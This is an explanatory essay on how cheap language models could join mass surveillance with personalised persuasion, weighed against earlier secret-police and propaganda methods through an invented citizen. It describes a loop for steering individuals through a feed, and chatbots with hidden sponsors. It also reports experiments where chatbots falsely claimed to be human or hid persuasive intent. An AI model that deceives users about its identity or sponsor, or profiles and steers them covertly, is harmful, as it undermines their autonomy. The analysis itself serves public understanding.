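# Mass surveillance and personalised manipulation with cheap AI, compared with earlier state propaganda and control

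## How watching people and shaping what they see fit together

Mass surveillance means collecting and examining information about a whole population, not only suspects. Propaganda is organised communication by which a state or movement tries to shape what a population believes or does. Authoritarian governments have long relied on both, but have mostly run them separately. Secret police opened letters and kept files on individuals, while newspapers and broadcasters carried one message to everybody, so what the police learned about a reader could hardly change what that reader saw in the newspaper.

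Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can read, classify, summarise and write it, bring surveillance and manipulation closer together because the same program can summarise a person's messages and draft a message to that person. Social platforms and advertisers already do something similar when they record what people do and choose what to show them next. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) treats monitoring people and manipulating the channels that inform them as parts of one practice, which it calls information control. The paper compares six AI systems in countries from the United States to China, and finds features that enable authoritarian practices under both democratic and autocratic governments.

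### The chain of steps

Controlling people through information can take seven steps:

1. Collect data about people, such as messages, calls, locations, purchases and viewing habits.
2. Read the data, that is, work out what it contains.
3. Profile the person.
4. Select content for that person, or write it.
5. Get the content seen.
6. Change a belief or an act.
7. Reward or punish what the person does.

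Few operations use all of these steps. An advertiser stops once the customer buys, and a secret police force can go straight from profiling someone to arresting them.

Surveillance covers collecting and reading data about people. Profiling means inferring their traits, views or likely behaviour from that data. British data protection law, as quoted in the ICO's *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, uses "profiling" more narrowly, for automated processing only. That definition includes a program that predicts someone's health, reliability or movements, but not a police officer's handwritten character sketch.

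Filtering means deciding which content a person sees and in what order. Censorship means removing or hiding content, or making it harder or riskier to find or publish. The two overlap, since a platform that pushes every post about a strike to the bottom of the feed does both. Persuasion, in the broad sense, means using communication to change what someone believes or does, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Propaganda can be fair or unfair, so a leaflet full of accurate figures may still be propaganda.

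Punishment also affects people who only hear about it. Someone who hears that a neighbour lost a job over a post may stop posting. Holding back from speaking, reading or acting for fear of being watched is called self-censorship. Sania and colleagues call a government's pre-emptive coercion and intimidation "anticipatory repression".

### One citizen, followed twice

Take Irena, an invented school cook. Her government plans to close the city's hospital and wants no crowd at Saturday's march against the closure.

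When human staff do the work, the post office hands over Irena's letters and the telephone exchange records her calls. Listening to an hour of calls takes at least an hour. A case officer reads the notes, adds what the caretaker of her building has overheard, and writes a page about her: her mother has a weak heart, and Irena is angry about the hospital, belongs to no party and may march. An official could now write her a letter that speaks to her worries, but that would take another afternoon, so she gets the same evening news as everyone else, with an item about a better hospital across the river. She may miss it, or watch it and not believe it. On Thursday an officer visits the headteacher, who then reminds Irena that her contract comes up for renewal in spring. The ministry can do all this for Irena but not for the whole city, so it has to guess in advance which people to focus on.

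Suppose the ministry now has an LLM, and Irena's phone company and messaging app supply the data. The model reads several years of her messages, finds the group chat about Saturday and writes much the same one-page profile, though it may mistake a joke for a plan. For Irena, whose mother is sick, it drafts a note on how fast ambulances reach the new cardiac ward. Her neighbour, who complains mostly about taxes, gets a different note. Fitting a message to one person's data is called personalisation. The model helps less with the remaining steps. The ministry still has to get the note to Irena, and it works only if she believes it or stays at home. The headteacher still has to make the threat, unless the ministry can act through a computer system that already decides whether Irena gets something she needs, such as a housing benefit.

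AI mainly lowers the cost of reading collected data, profiling people and writing messages, because these tasks consist of working with text. Phones and digital records had already made data cheap to collect, but the data become more valuable once a program can read what staff had no time to read. Whether and how often a person receives a message depends largely on who controls the channel. Cheaper text also does not necessarily make people easier to persuade.

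Companies that sell access to LLMs usually charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. If Irena writes and receives 300,000 words of messages in a year, the model has to process about 400,000 tokens. The ministry pays for those tokens instead of a clerk's hours.

### How a feed ranks posts

For many people the channel is a social media feed, and a feed algorithm, the program that selects and ranks posts for each user, governs exposure. The social network X publishes code for its own. According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the code release from the AI company behind the network, the program gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the platform at large. A model then predicts how likely this user is to like, reply to, repost or click on each post. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

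score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

In an invented example of how the weights work, a like counts 1, a reply 10, and a click on "not interested" minus 50. For one post about the march, Irena has a 10% chance of liking, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of clicking "not interested", which gives 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. For a recipe, the chances are 20%, 0.1% and 0.2%, which gives 0.20 + 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.11. The march post ranks higher, although she is twice as likely to like the recipe. The platform could reverse the order by cutting the weight on replies to 1, without altering or removing either post. Platforms often adjust such weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted of the code that Twitter released in 2023.

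### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

Most people accept that a government may argue for closing a hospital, but object if it tricks them into agreeing. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish persuasion from manipulation by the means used. Rationally persuasive AI relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative AI exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* put more emphasis on openness, describing manipulation as mostly covert and harmful to autonomy, and persuasion as transparent and leaving people able to weigh what they hear.

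Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposals into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each group leaves out some cases. Nagging, for instance, hides nothing, but many people call it manipulative. For messages and feeds, the most useful formula is one the entry quotes from the philosopher Alan Strudler. Under it, an influence is manipulative if it has the desired effect only because the person is unaware of how it came about. Strudler offers this as a sufficient condition for manipulation, not a complete account of it.

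The ministry's note to Irena about ambulances is true, and the ministry chose it because her messages showed that she fears for her mother. Appealing to her fear does not in itself make the note wrong. The European Commission allows persuasion to appeal to emotions as well as reason, and few people object to graphic warnings about smoking, even when they tell the smoker nothing new. Ambulance times are also directly relevant to whether the closure is a bad idea. The judgement changes if the ministry exaggerates the danger, or keeps her attention on ambulances so that she overlooks the loss of two hundred beds.

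Secretly reading Irena's messages is harder to classify. The Commission considers it manipulation when a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions to offer them more expensive goods when they are most likely to buy, but it does not regard advertising tailored to people's preferences as manipulative in itself. Strudler's formula gives a workable answer. If the argument would still persuade Irena after she learned why she had received it, the argument is fair, and the spying is a separate wrong.

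A feed can leave out one side of an issue and still contain only true posts. Its owner may reply that every feed leaves out nearly everything, so some tilt is unavoidable. Some people defend "nudges", small changes in how choices appear that steer people without forcing them, in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that a passenger on a packed train cannot avoid bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to shove a rival out of the door.

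Whether a feed counts as manipulative can depend on intent. Suppose Irena sees only posts in favour of the march because those are the posts she clicks. Nobody has set out to mislead her, so definitions that require such an intent would not count the feed as manipulative. The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition might, because it includes influence by someone who does not care whether the method gives people good reasons. Suppose instead that the ministry has told the platform to bury the organisers' posts, and Irena takes the feed for a fair sample of opinion in her city. Burying them deceives her. If the platform announced the policy, it would be practising censorship without manipulation, because Irena would know to look elsewhere, though she might not find another source.

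The chatbot that hides who pays for it is the clearest of the three. Irena asks a free chatbot whether the closure makes sense, without being told that the ministry funds it. People trust advice less when it comes from a party with a stake in the outcome, but they can't do this when the party is hidden. If Irena would have trusted the answer less had she known the sponsor, the answer worked by deceiving her, even if every sentence in it was true. Disclosure rules may miss this. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, the EU's AI Act requires providers to inform people from 2 August 2026 when they are interacting with an AI system. Irena would then know that she is talking to a machine, but not who pays for it.

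*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) judges LLMs' influence on opinion by comparing it with that of deliberative polls, which avoids having to agree first on which opinions are right. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after studying balanced briefings, questioning experts and debating. On 65 policy proposals, conversations with six LLMs shifted opinion in broadly the same directions as earlier polls had. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chatbots did not. Matching directions are limited evidence about how the models changed people's minds, since a trick can lead people to the same conclusion as deliberation. The study also set the models up as discussion partners, which a ministry trying to win support for closing a hospital would not do.

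### What a percentage-point effect is

Much of the evidence on whether AI changes people's minds comes from randomised experiments. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance. One group receives the message and another receives a placebo, which is similar in form but unrelated to the topic. Researchers then measure the effect as the difference between the groups' answers.

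Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, assigned 5,198 people to a conversation with a chatbot, a video of a human advocate or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the advocate both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that American states charge their residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points compared with the unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's effect relative to the unrelated video fell from 0.36 points to 0.21 after five weeks. The chatbot used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so current systems may be more persuasive.

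Some of the chatbots in that experiment falsely claimed to be human, which made no measurable difference to the result. So an effect size can measure how much people were persuaded, but not whether the methods were fair.

In an experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, people who discussed national political issues with a chatbot changed their answers by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure counts movement in either direction, including the drift that appears whenever people answer the same question twice, so it needs to be read against a comparison group. To separate the effect of the political discussion from this drift, the researchers had a quarter of their 4,088 participants chat with the same models about travel.

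Researchers running an experiment show participants the message, but elsewhere, as Chen and colleagues stress, a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. The effect on a population is roughly the share of people exposed multiplied by the effect on them. If one citizen in ten opened the chat, a 13-point effect would shrink to 1.3 points across the population.

### Three views of the danger

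People who study these risks disagree about which parts of surveillance and manipulation matter most. Some argue that a shortage of human labour used to limit spying, and that because cheap AI can now do the reading and writing, a government or company can watch and steer a whole population person by person. Sceptics reply that mass persuasion will stay hard however cheap the messages become, because people have limited attention and their beliefs are hard to change. Others think the danger lies in monitoring and censorship, which can keep people silent and uninformed without persuading them of anything.

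## The view that cheap AI makes control of a whole population practicable

The best-known statement of the argument about labour is *AI and Mass Spying* (2023), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Schneier distinguishes spying from surveillance. A private detective who spies on you hides a microphone and reports what you said, while one who puts you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought. His sense of "surveillance" is narrower than the usual one, which covers both.

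Before the internet, surveillance meant following someone around. Phones, bank cards and apps now record most people's movements and purchases, and computers can store and search this data cheaply. Spying on conversations stayed expensive because, even when police tapped a phone or a government broke into one with a spyware company's help, somebody still had to listen and work out what mattered. Chinese censors could block posts containing particular words, but users easily got round this. Schneier argues that the need for human labour therefore limited spying, and that AI is about to remove this limit because a model can summarise an hour's meeting in a page and sort millions of conversations by topic.

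Cheap AI would also widen the range of searches a government can run without a suspect. Officials can already search stored location data for pairs of phones that approached each other, turned off and came back on an hour later, moving apart. Schneier expects similar searches to become possible for speech. An official could ask who plans to attend a protest, or whether anyone told a person to do what they did. To map an organisation, the official could look for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then trace whom those people pass them on to. Irena's ministry would then no longer have to guess in advance whom to watch.

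Other writers extend the argument from watching people to steering them. In full, it has five premises:

1. Companies and governments already hold, or can get, detailed data about nearly everyone.
2. A shortage of human labour has kept them from reading most of it.
3. Language models end the shortage.
4. A profile drawn from the data can also guide what each person sees.
5. Whoever controls the feed or the chatbot can measure each person's response and adjust the content.

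Few people defend all five. Schneier expects people under constant watch to conform and censor themselves, and expects marketers to exploit their secrets, but he does not claim that a government could make them believe whatever it likes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to claiming this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He predicts that much more powerful models, embedded in people's lives for months or years, could probably brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology.

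### The data already exist

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved from Google to Anthropic in 2025, thinks mass surveillance lacks only the ability to process the data. He writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) that every action a person takes can already leave a record. Governments can buy these records from data brokers instead of collecting them. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), US Special Operations Command reportedly bought location data that came from a Muslim prayer app, and several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

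Most of these records mean little on their own. Amodei (2026) warned that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He wrote this in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the uses of its models. Irena's bus card shows a weekly trip across the city, her bank card shows a pharmacy, and her browser shows a search for heart failure. Someone who combined these records could guess that she has a sick relative and which hospital is treating them.

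The premise holds better for movements and purchases than for speech. Schneier observes that home assistants such as Alexa listen all the time but that the companies do not yet save the conversations. The premise would be false for speech if people kept their political talk to kitchens and encrypted messages, and the state could not get access by buying, demanding or hacking it. Amodei doubts that these conversations would stay private. In his account, sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system, and a government could build or commandeer devices that record people in person.

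### Labour was the limit

*Large Language Models Will Be Great for Censorship* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the history of censorship to support the claim about labour. Officials in tsarist Russia and the Eastern bloc were supposed to review everything before the public saw it. They found the work extremely boring, skipped much of it and let through obviously subversive books. Marx's *Capital* entered Russia legally because it looked like dull economics. Such states controlled people mainly through fear. Nobody knew exactly what was forbidden, so most people avoided anything close to it. Secret police could not listen to every minute of every recording, so they relied on networks of informers to watch chosen targets.

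Some of the post's own examples point to a different weakness, which is poor judgement by officials. Nikolay Chernyshevsky was a political prisoner when he wrote *What Is to Be Done?*, the 1863 novel that Lenin treasured, and both a prison censor and a publication censor let it through. The Russian state surely had time to read one novel by a known radical. In Xinjiang, where China has spent heavily on monitoring Muslim minorities, checkpoint guards searched a man's phone without noticing the software he used to get round internet controls. More guards of the same kind would probably have missed it too. To do better than these officials, a model would need good judgement as well as speed.

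Law has also limited spying. Carlini recalls that wiretapping in the 1950s let one person monitor many telephone lines, and that Congress and the courts responded by requiring officials to follow procedures before listening in. In *AI and Spying* (2025), a law-journal version of the earlier essay, Schneier says that labour has "always" limited mass spying. But he describes the article he cites in support, by Gregory Brazeal, as treating the cost of labour as one factor among others.

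This view assumes that earlier secret police forces were limited by a shortage of staff to read what they gathered. Police archives could refute this if they show that a force had enough readers and still failed to foresee or contain the opposition.

### Models end the shortage

The LessWrong post estimates that the *New York Times* publishes about 120,000 words a day. A fast reader, at 300 words a minute, would need between six and seven hours to read them. GPT-4 could read them almost instantly for $7.20 at 2023 prices, or just over a dollar for each hour of human reading.

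Speed matters to censors as much as price. When the tennis player Peng Shuai accused a Chinese party official, censors quickly removed the accusation, but many outraged citizens had already seen it. According to the post, models will probably check messages in the seconds before they are sent, so they could block news of a scandal before a human censor notices it. If policy later changed, the same system could remove old messages without announcement.

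Models can also process material that older software could not use. Just Security explains that earlier intelligence tools linked databases through shared identifiers, such as names or telephone numbers, and that analysts first had to sort the information into categories. An LLM can take in raw transcripts and posts, and an analyst can search by trait instead of name, for instance by asking who is likely to join a protest. Amodei imagines a complete list of everyone who disagrees with the government on any number of issues, including people who have never openly said so.

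Models make mistakes, but Schneier points out that human listeners also miss things and that models are improving quickly. Carlini doubts that the people in power will care if a system wrongly flags one person in a few thousand. The LessWrong post goes further and argues that censorship does not have to be accurate to work, because people who lose harmless posts will complain and then learn to work around the system.

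These replies are convincing for censorship, where a mistake does the state almost no harm, but weaker for finding opponents. If a model wrongly flags one person in 2,000 in a city of ten million, the police must investigate 5,000 innocent people, and part of the labour shortage returns. A government could skip the checks and punish everyone flagged, but people have less reason to keep quiet if they may be punished whatever they write.

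The figure to watch is therefore the number of analysts security services need for each person they monitor. If they adopted AI widely and that number did not fall, because checking the output took as long as reading the messages had, the labour shortage would not have ended.

### From reading people to steering them

Google used to talk about choosing advertisements by the content of people's Gmail messages, but later stopped doing it. Schneier thinks it almost certainly stopped because advertisers learned too little from keywords. They would learn far more from a model that can pick out moods, worries and secrets, and Schneier expects that once one company uses such data, its competitors will follow. A government could use the same profile to choose news for Irena. This premise would fail if personalised messages persuaded people no better than the best single message sent to everybody,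 which experiments can test. The police could then still use the profile to find Irena, even though it would not help the ministry to convince her.

The argument that a controller can keep adjusting how it targets people is older than today's chatbots. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made an early version of it in the essay *What Worries Me About AI* (March 2018). He sums up the essay as advice to developers to give people AI as a tool for gaining more control over their lives, and never to use it to manipulate them. In the same month, according to VentureBeat's *Google's François Chollet*, he warned on Twitter that Facebook's work on AI could lead to "mass population control".

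Chollet went through the mechanism in a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. The controller needs data about what people do online and control over what they see there. It can then repeat four steps:

1. Estimate the person's present state of mind from what they read, write and click.
2. Predict how they would react to each available piece of content.
3. Show them the piece that should move them furthest in the desired direction.
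4. Observe what they do, and start again from the new estimate.

Suppose the ministry's system puts the chance that Irena will march on Saturday at 60%. It predicts that the note about ambulances would lower this to 55% and that a report of fights at the last march would lower it to 50%, so it shows her the report. That evening she tells a friend that she is going anyway. The system raises its estimate to 62%, lowers its estimate of how well frightening reports work on people like her, and shows her the note about ambulances on Friday. One wrong guess does the ministry very little harm, and the correction improves the system's guesses about thousands of similar people.

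Chollet describes how the controller of a platform could influence a user's opinions without writing anything, by encouraging the user to post about politics and then choosing who sees the posts. If the controller likes an opinion, it shows the post to people who will agree, and their approval strengthens the belief. If it dislikes the opinion, it shows the post to opponents, whose attacks make the user hesitate to post it again. When Lex Fridman, the host, suggested that an algorithm could turn everybody into a Republican or everybody into a Democrat, Chollet agreed, and compared the mind to a computer program with many vulnerabilities. The comparison explains why someone might try this, but not how far people's opinions would move.

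Chollet said at the time that feed algorithms had no explicit political goal and aimed to maximise engagement. A government that took over a platform could change the goal, but it would also need to measure something other than engagement. X's published code predicts likes, replies and clicks, but Irena may click on a post because it annoys her. Her private messages are better evidence of what she believes, and an LLM can read them. The ministry can then learn whether its propaganda is working, so surveillance makes manipulation more effective.

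Fear could make it harder to measure whether the persuasion works. Once Irena suspects that the ministry reads her messages, she may write what it wants to hear, and the system will wrongly record that it has persuaded her. A government that both intimidates people and tries to persuade them risks no longer knowing what they think. Irena's opinion may also change for other reasons, such as a bad week for her mother, so the ministry would have to leave some people alone for comparison.

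The loop would be much less dangerous if its effects did not accumulate. Researchers might find that the tenth message barely changes people's views, that people drift back to their old views between messages, or that repeated adjustment raises clicks without changing votes or attendance at marches. Amodei considers whether people could be made immune to propaganda, but argues that such defences would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's, which a repressed population would not have.

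### Fewer people who can refuse

A ruler who spies on a whole country with human staff has to trust a great many people. Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out orders, and people often refuse to go beyond a certain point. Autocracies run with AI, he argues, would lose this limit. Carlini argues that a clerk who reads private letters may decide the work is wrong and refuse to do it, or tell the press about it, whereas a language model will never refuse. Officials would also find the work easier to live with, because they would see how many people were deported but no details of their lives.

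The argument also applies to democracies. Amodei notes that they have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, and worries that tools that need very few operators could bypass these safeguards. Carlini adds that most people break some minor law, such as by speeding or driving with a broken tail light, and get away with it because police time is expensive. With automatic monitoring, a government could enforce every such law, or enforce them only against people it disliked.

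Carlini's claim that a model will never refuse is too strong. Developers train many models to decline some requests, and Anthropic would not accept mass domestic surveillance as a use of its models. A government that rents a model depends on the company that provides it. One that trains its own, or downloads one and removes the restrictions, would still depend on the engineers who run the system, and one engineer could leak more than any single informer ever knew. It would also need people to make arrests.

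Two findings would count heavily against the loyalty argument. One would be that informers and censors in earlier states hardly ever refused orders, because replacing them would then remove very little restraint. The other would be that governments that automate their monitoring still employ as many informers and police as before, and so still need their obedience.

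## The view that changing minds on a mass scale will stay hard

A government could know everything about a citizen and still fail to change her mind. Many researchers who study political communication expect this to remain the usual outcome. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez (2026) predict that fears about AI's effect on what people see and believe will prove exaggerated. They expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them, most people to keep consuming relatively little political news, and lasting shifts in public opinion to remain difficult to bring about.

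Evidence from political advertising supports this view. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 American election cycle. Yet Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, as Simon and Altay (2025) recount in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. Another team removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates.

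Sceptics give four arguments that changing minds on a mass scale will stay hard even with AI. The arguments concern supply, demand, exposure and rivalry, and any one of them can fail even if the others hold.

### Misleading content was already cheap

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made an early version of the case in *Misinformation reloaded*, within a year of ChatGPT's release. They argue that extra misleading content can find more readers only if producers previously could not make enough of it or people wanted stories they could not find. They see no sign of either. Anyone can already invent a story for free, and most false posts online go unnoticed. Producers have also long been able to make more realistic fakes with Photoshop, but many settle for a cropped photograph or a real picture taken out of context, because a crude fake is enough if it supports what its audience already thinks.

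AI content made up a small part of what spread during the 2024 elections. Simon and Altay cite a study of WhatsApp in India that found AI content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election. These counts miss any AI text that nobody recognised, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

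Honest publishers can use AI too. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance, because people see so much more reliable content. This estimate assumes a healthy supply of reliable news. In *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem*, the economists Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) model news producers who depend on reader visits for income, and they count damage to that income among AI's effects. Simon, Altay and Mercier also warn that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, so their estimate offers little reassurance about countries where the government runs the news.

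A better reply to the supply argument is that producers can use the labour they save to expand their campaigns. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Russian-backed site that published much more once it adopted AI, while readers found its articles as credible and persuasive as before. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study in Taiwan and India, found that AI helped people work across languages and formats and evade detection. *The Disinformation Machine*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, adds that staff who no longer have to write can spend their time on other parts of a campaign, such as creating fake accounts. Those accounts help with distribution, which the sceptics regard as the harder problem.

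The supply argument is also about falsehoods, whereas the ministry's note to Irena is true. She could already find plenty of lies about hospitals online, but nobody had written her an accurate message about ambulances, prompted by her mother's weak heart. Messages of that kind were scarce, though Simon and Altay see only thin evidence that they work better than one good message for everybody.

### Demand and attention are limited

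People who read a lot of misleading content mostly seek it out. They are a small, vocal minority who tend to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. As Simon, Altay and Mercier point out, conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Differences in demand explain this better than differences in supply.

Most other people give politics little time, and cheaper messages do not give Irena more time to read them. If the ministry sends her ten notes about ambulances instead of one, she can ignore all ten.

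Repeated messages may achieve little even when they reach people. In an experiment that Simon and Altay describe, about 1.7 million voters whom the researchers considered persuadable received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The campaign produced only small differences in turnout. This is the best evidence against the idea that many weak messages add up to a strong one, although the advertisements could not reply to voters or adapt to each one's reactions.

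Smaller experiments reveal little about the effects of repetition. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last for up to a week. It also concluded that detecting a build-up from several doses of partisan media would require an unrealistic number of participants. Small studies that find no build-up are therefore weak evidence that none exists.

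The attention argument is much weaker when people start the conversation themselves. The ministry has to compete for Irena's attention when it sends her a note, but not when she asks its chatbot whether the closure makes sense. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that some of them ask about politics. According to Simon and Altay, only 7% of respondents in a 2025 survey of 46 markets used generative AI for news. But that figure may leave out someone like Irena, who would probably not call a question about her mother's hospital "news".

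*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products to people whose attention it already had, as they chose something for themselves. Even when the researchers labelled these products and told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some items, 55.5% picked a sponsored one. When they told the model to hide its persuasive intent, the share fell to 40.7%, still more than when they merely placed the products among the options. Political persuasion may be harder, because people usually care more about which party they support than about which product they buy.

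Simon and Altay doubt that even a trusted AI companion would have much political influence, and they compare it to a spouse. Couples tend to share political views because people choose partners who already agree with them, and there is little evidence that partners persuade each other. If years of marriage don't change someone's politics, an app probably won't either. This is a sensible check on Amodei's prediction of mass brainwashing, but the comparison is loose. Couples who agree from the start have little to persuade each other of, and few spouses set out to change the other's vote and track which arguments work.

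The two researchers concede that they cannot rule out an AI company biasing its own system, to please politicians or for its own ends. They expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts, and that a public backlash and action by regulators would follow. These safeguards need a free press and a regulator independent of whoever is biasing the system, so they would not restrain Irena's ministry if it controlled both the press and the regulator.

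### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that most studies measure how far a message moves the people who see it and neglect how many people see it, which matters more.

Suppose an ordinary message reaches 100,000 people and persuades 1% of them, or 1,000 people. A message that is twice as persuasive but reaches only 1,000 people persuades 2% of them, or 20 people. The ordinary message persuades fifty times as many people. To match that, the more persuasive message would have to persuade everyone it reached.

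These numbers are invented, but Tappin argues that the real ones follow the same pattern. High-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. In the first experiment of a contest between humans and AI run by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems moved opinions on British policy issues by about 12.9 percentage points, elite debaters by 8.3 and randomly recruited members of the public by 4.7. This fits Tappin's argument, since the AI systems were less than three times as persuasive as the members of the public.

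Changing the technique makes even less difference to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested eight strategies for getting people to sign real petitions. The weakest raised signing by 16.2 points and the strongest by 23.7. The researchers had paid participants to chat, and they suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to see the message or engage with it at all.

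Chen and colleagues tested how many people would talk to a political chatbot by advertising one on Meta's platforms and offering a dollar to anyone who did. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73, fewer than 1%, wrote the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, if each were as effective as in the experiments, 57,000 votes. The researchers estimated that each persuaded voter would cost less than with ordinary advertising, but they could not see how to find enough people willing to talk to the chatbot.

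Messages that reach more people can also be less persuasive. In *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, Tucker (2012) found that online video advertisements with a million more views were on average 10% less persuasive. The extra views more than made up for this until an advertisement had been seen three or four million times, so most campaigns still benefited from a larger audience.

Tappin's argument is hard to dispute, but AI persuasion can still do harm. A campaign has to compete for exposure, while whoever runs the feed or the chatbot can get it much more easily. If the ministry can put the more persuasive message in front of all 100,000 people, it persuades 2,000 of them instead of 1,000. A popular chatbot can also talk to millions of people individually, whereas broadcasters could reach millions only with a single message and canvassers could hold real conversations with only a few people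 a day. For Irena's country, the exposure argument suggests watching who owns the channel more closely than how well the messages are written.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Sceptics can fairly say that this is far from a durable change of opinion. A government that wants a lasting majority would have to keep the conversations going, and nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it. But if the ministry is concerned with a march on Saturday, the effect needs to last only until then.

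The ministry may not need to change Irena's opinion. In the petition experiments, the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so studies that measure only opinion can miss an effect on behaviour. But the experiments did not test getting opponents to stay at home, which is harder than getting sympathisers to sign a petition.

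### Rivals have the same tools

In a contested election, each side can counter the other's persuasion. If a ministry's chatbot moves undecided voters five points towards supporting a hospital closure, and the campaigners' chatbot moves the same voters five points back, neither side gains. Both have to keep paying for their chatbots, because whichever side stops will lose support. Simon and Altay observe that political actors have usually adopted each other's innovations. In Argentina's 2023 election, both main candidates used AI to produce flattering images of themselves and unflattering ones of their opponent.

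Opposing campaigns only partly cancel each other out when one side has better models, more money or more data. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could strengthen those who already have the most resources, although low-cost access could also help small charities and local activists against richer opponents. Even with equal access, the companies that supply the models can decide which positions the models will argue for. If every party rents the same model and it argues more readily for one of them, the supplier gives that party an advantage without campaigning for it.

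Opposing messages also cancel out only if both sides reach the same people, so the argument fails where one side controls the channel. The organisers of a march may have a model as good as a government ministry's, but it helps them very little if the ministry runs the evening news and has told the platform to make their posts hard to find.

Simon and Altay themselves describe conditions under which mass persuasion works. When Queen Elizabeth II died, almost everybody quickly accepted it because the sources they trusted all reported it. Competing media agree on such a fact when the evidence is good. A government that controls every outlet can produce the same agreement without the evidence, and this can persuade people who still trust the outlets. If Irena has come to assume that they all repeat the ministry's line, she learns nothing about the hospital from their agreement.

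### The exceptions sceptics allow

Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to have important political effects, but mainly outside mass persuasion. One risk they identify is that states that control AI development will build their preferred account of events into the models. A citizen who asks such a model about a banned protest may get the official version without opening a state newspaper. The attention and rivalry arguments are weakest in this case, because the citizen starts the conversation and the state has no competitor in it. Experiments are needed to measure how much slanted answers change opinion.

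The other exception is actors with little capacity, because AI lets them monitor more people and produce more content. A rich state could already hire thousands of censors and propagandists, so cheaper labour changes less for it. A poor government, a provincial police force or a small political movement that could not hire so many people may now be able to do some of the same work with a few staff and a rented model. The sceptics accept much of Schneier's argument about labour for these weaker actors.

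They can accept it without giving up their doubts about persuasion, because monitoring does not need an audience.

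## The view that the danger lies in monitoring and censorship, not persuasion

A ruler can stay in power without persuading Irena if she stays at home on Saturday, never hears about the march, or thinks nobody else is going. People who hold this view can share Nyhan and colleagues' doubts about mass persuasion and still expect AI to strengthen such rulers. Political scientists described most of these mechanisms before LLMs were widely used, so their theories suggest what AI might change but do not test it.

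### Fear, friction and flooding

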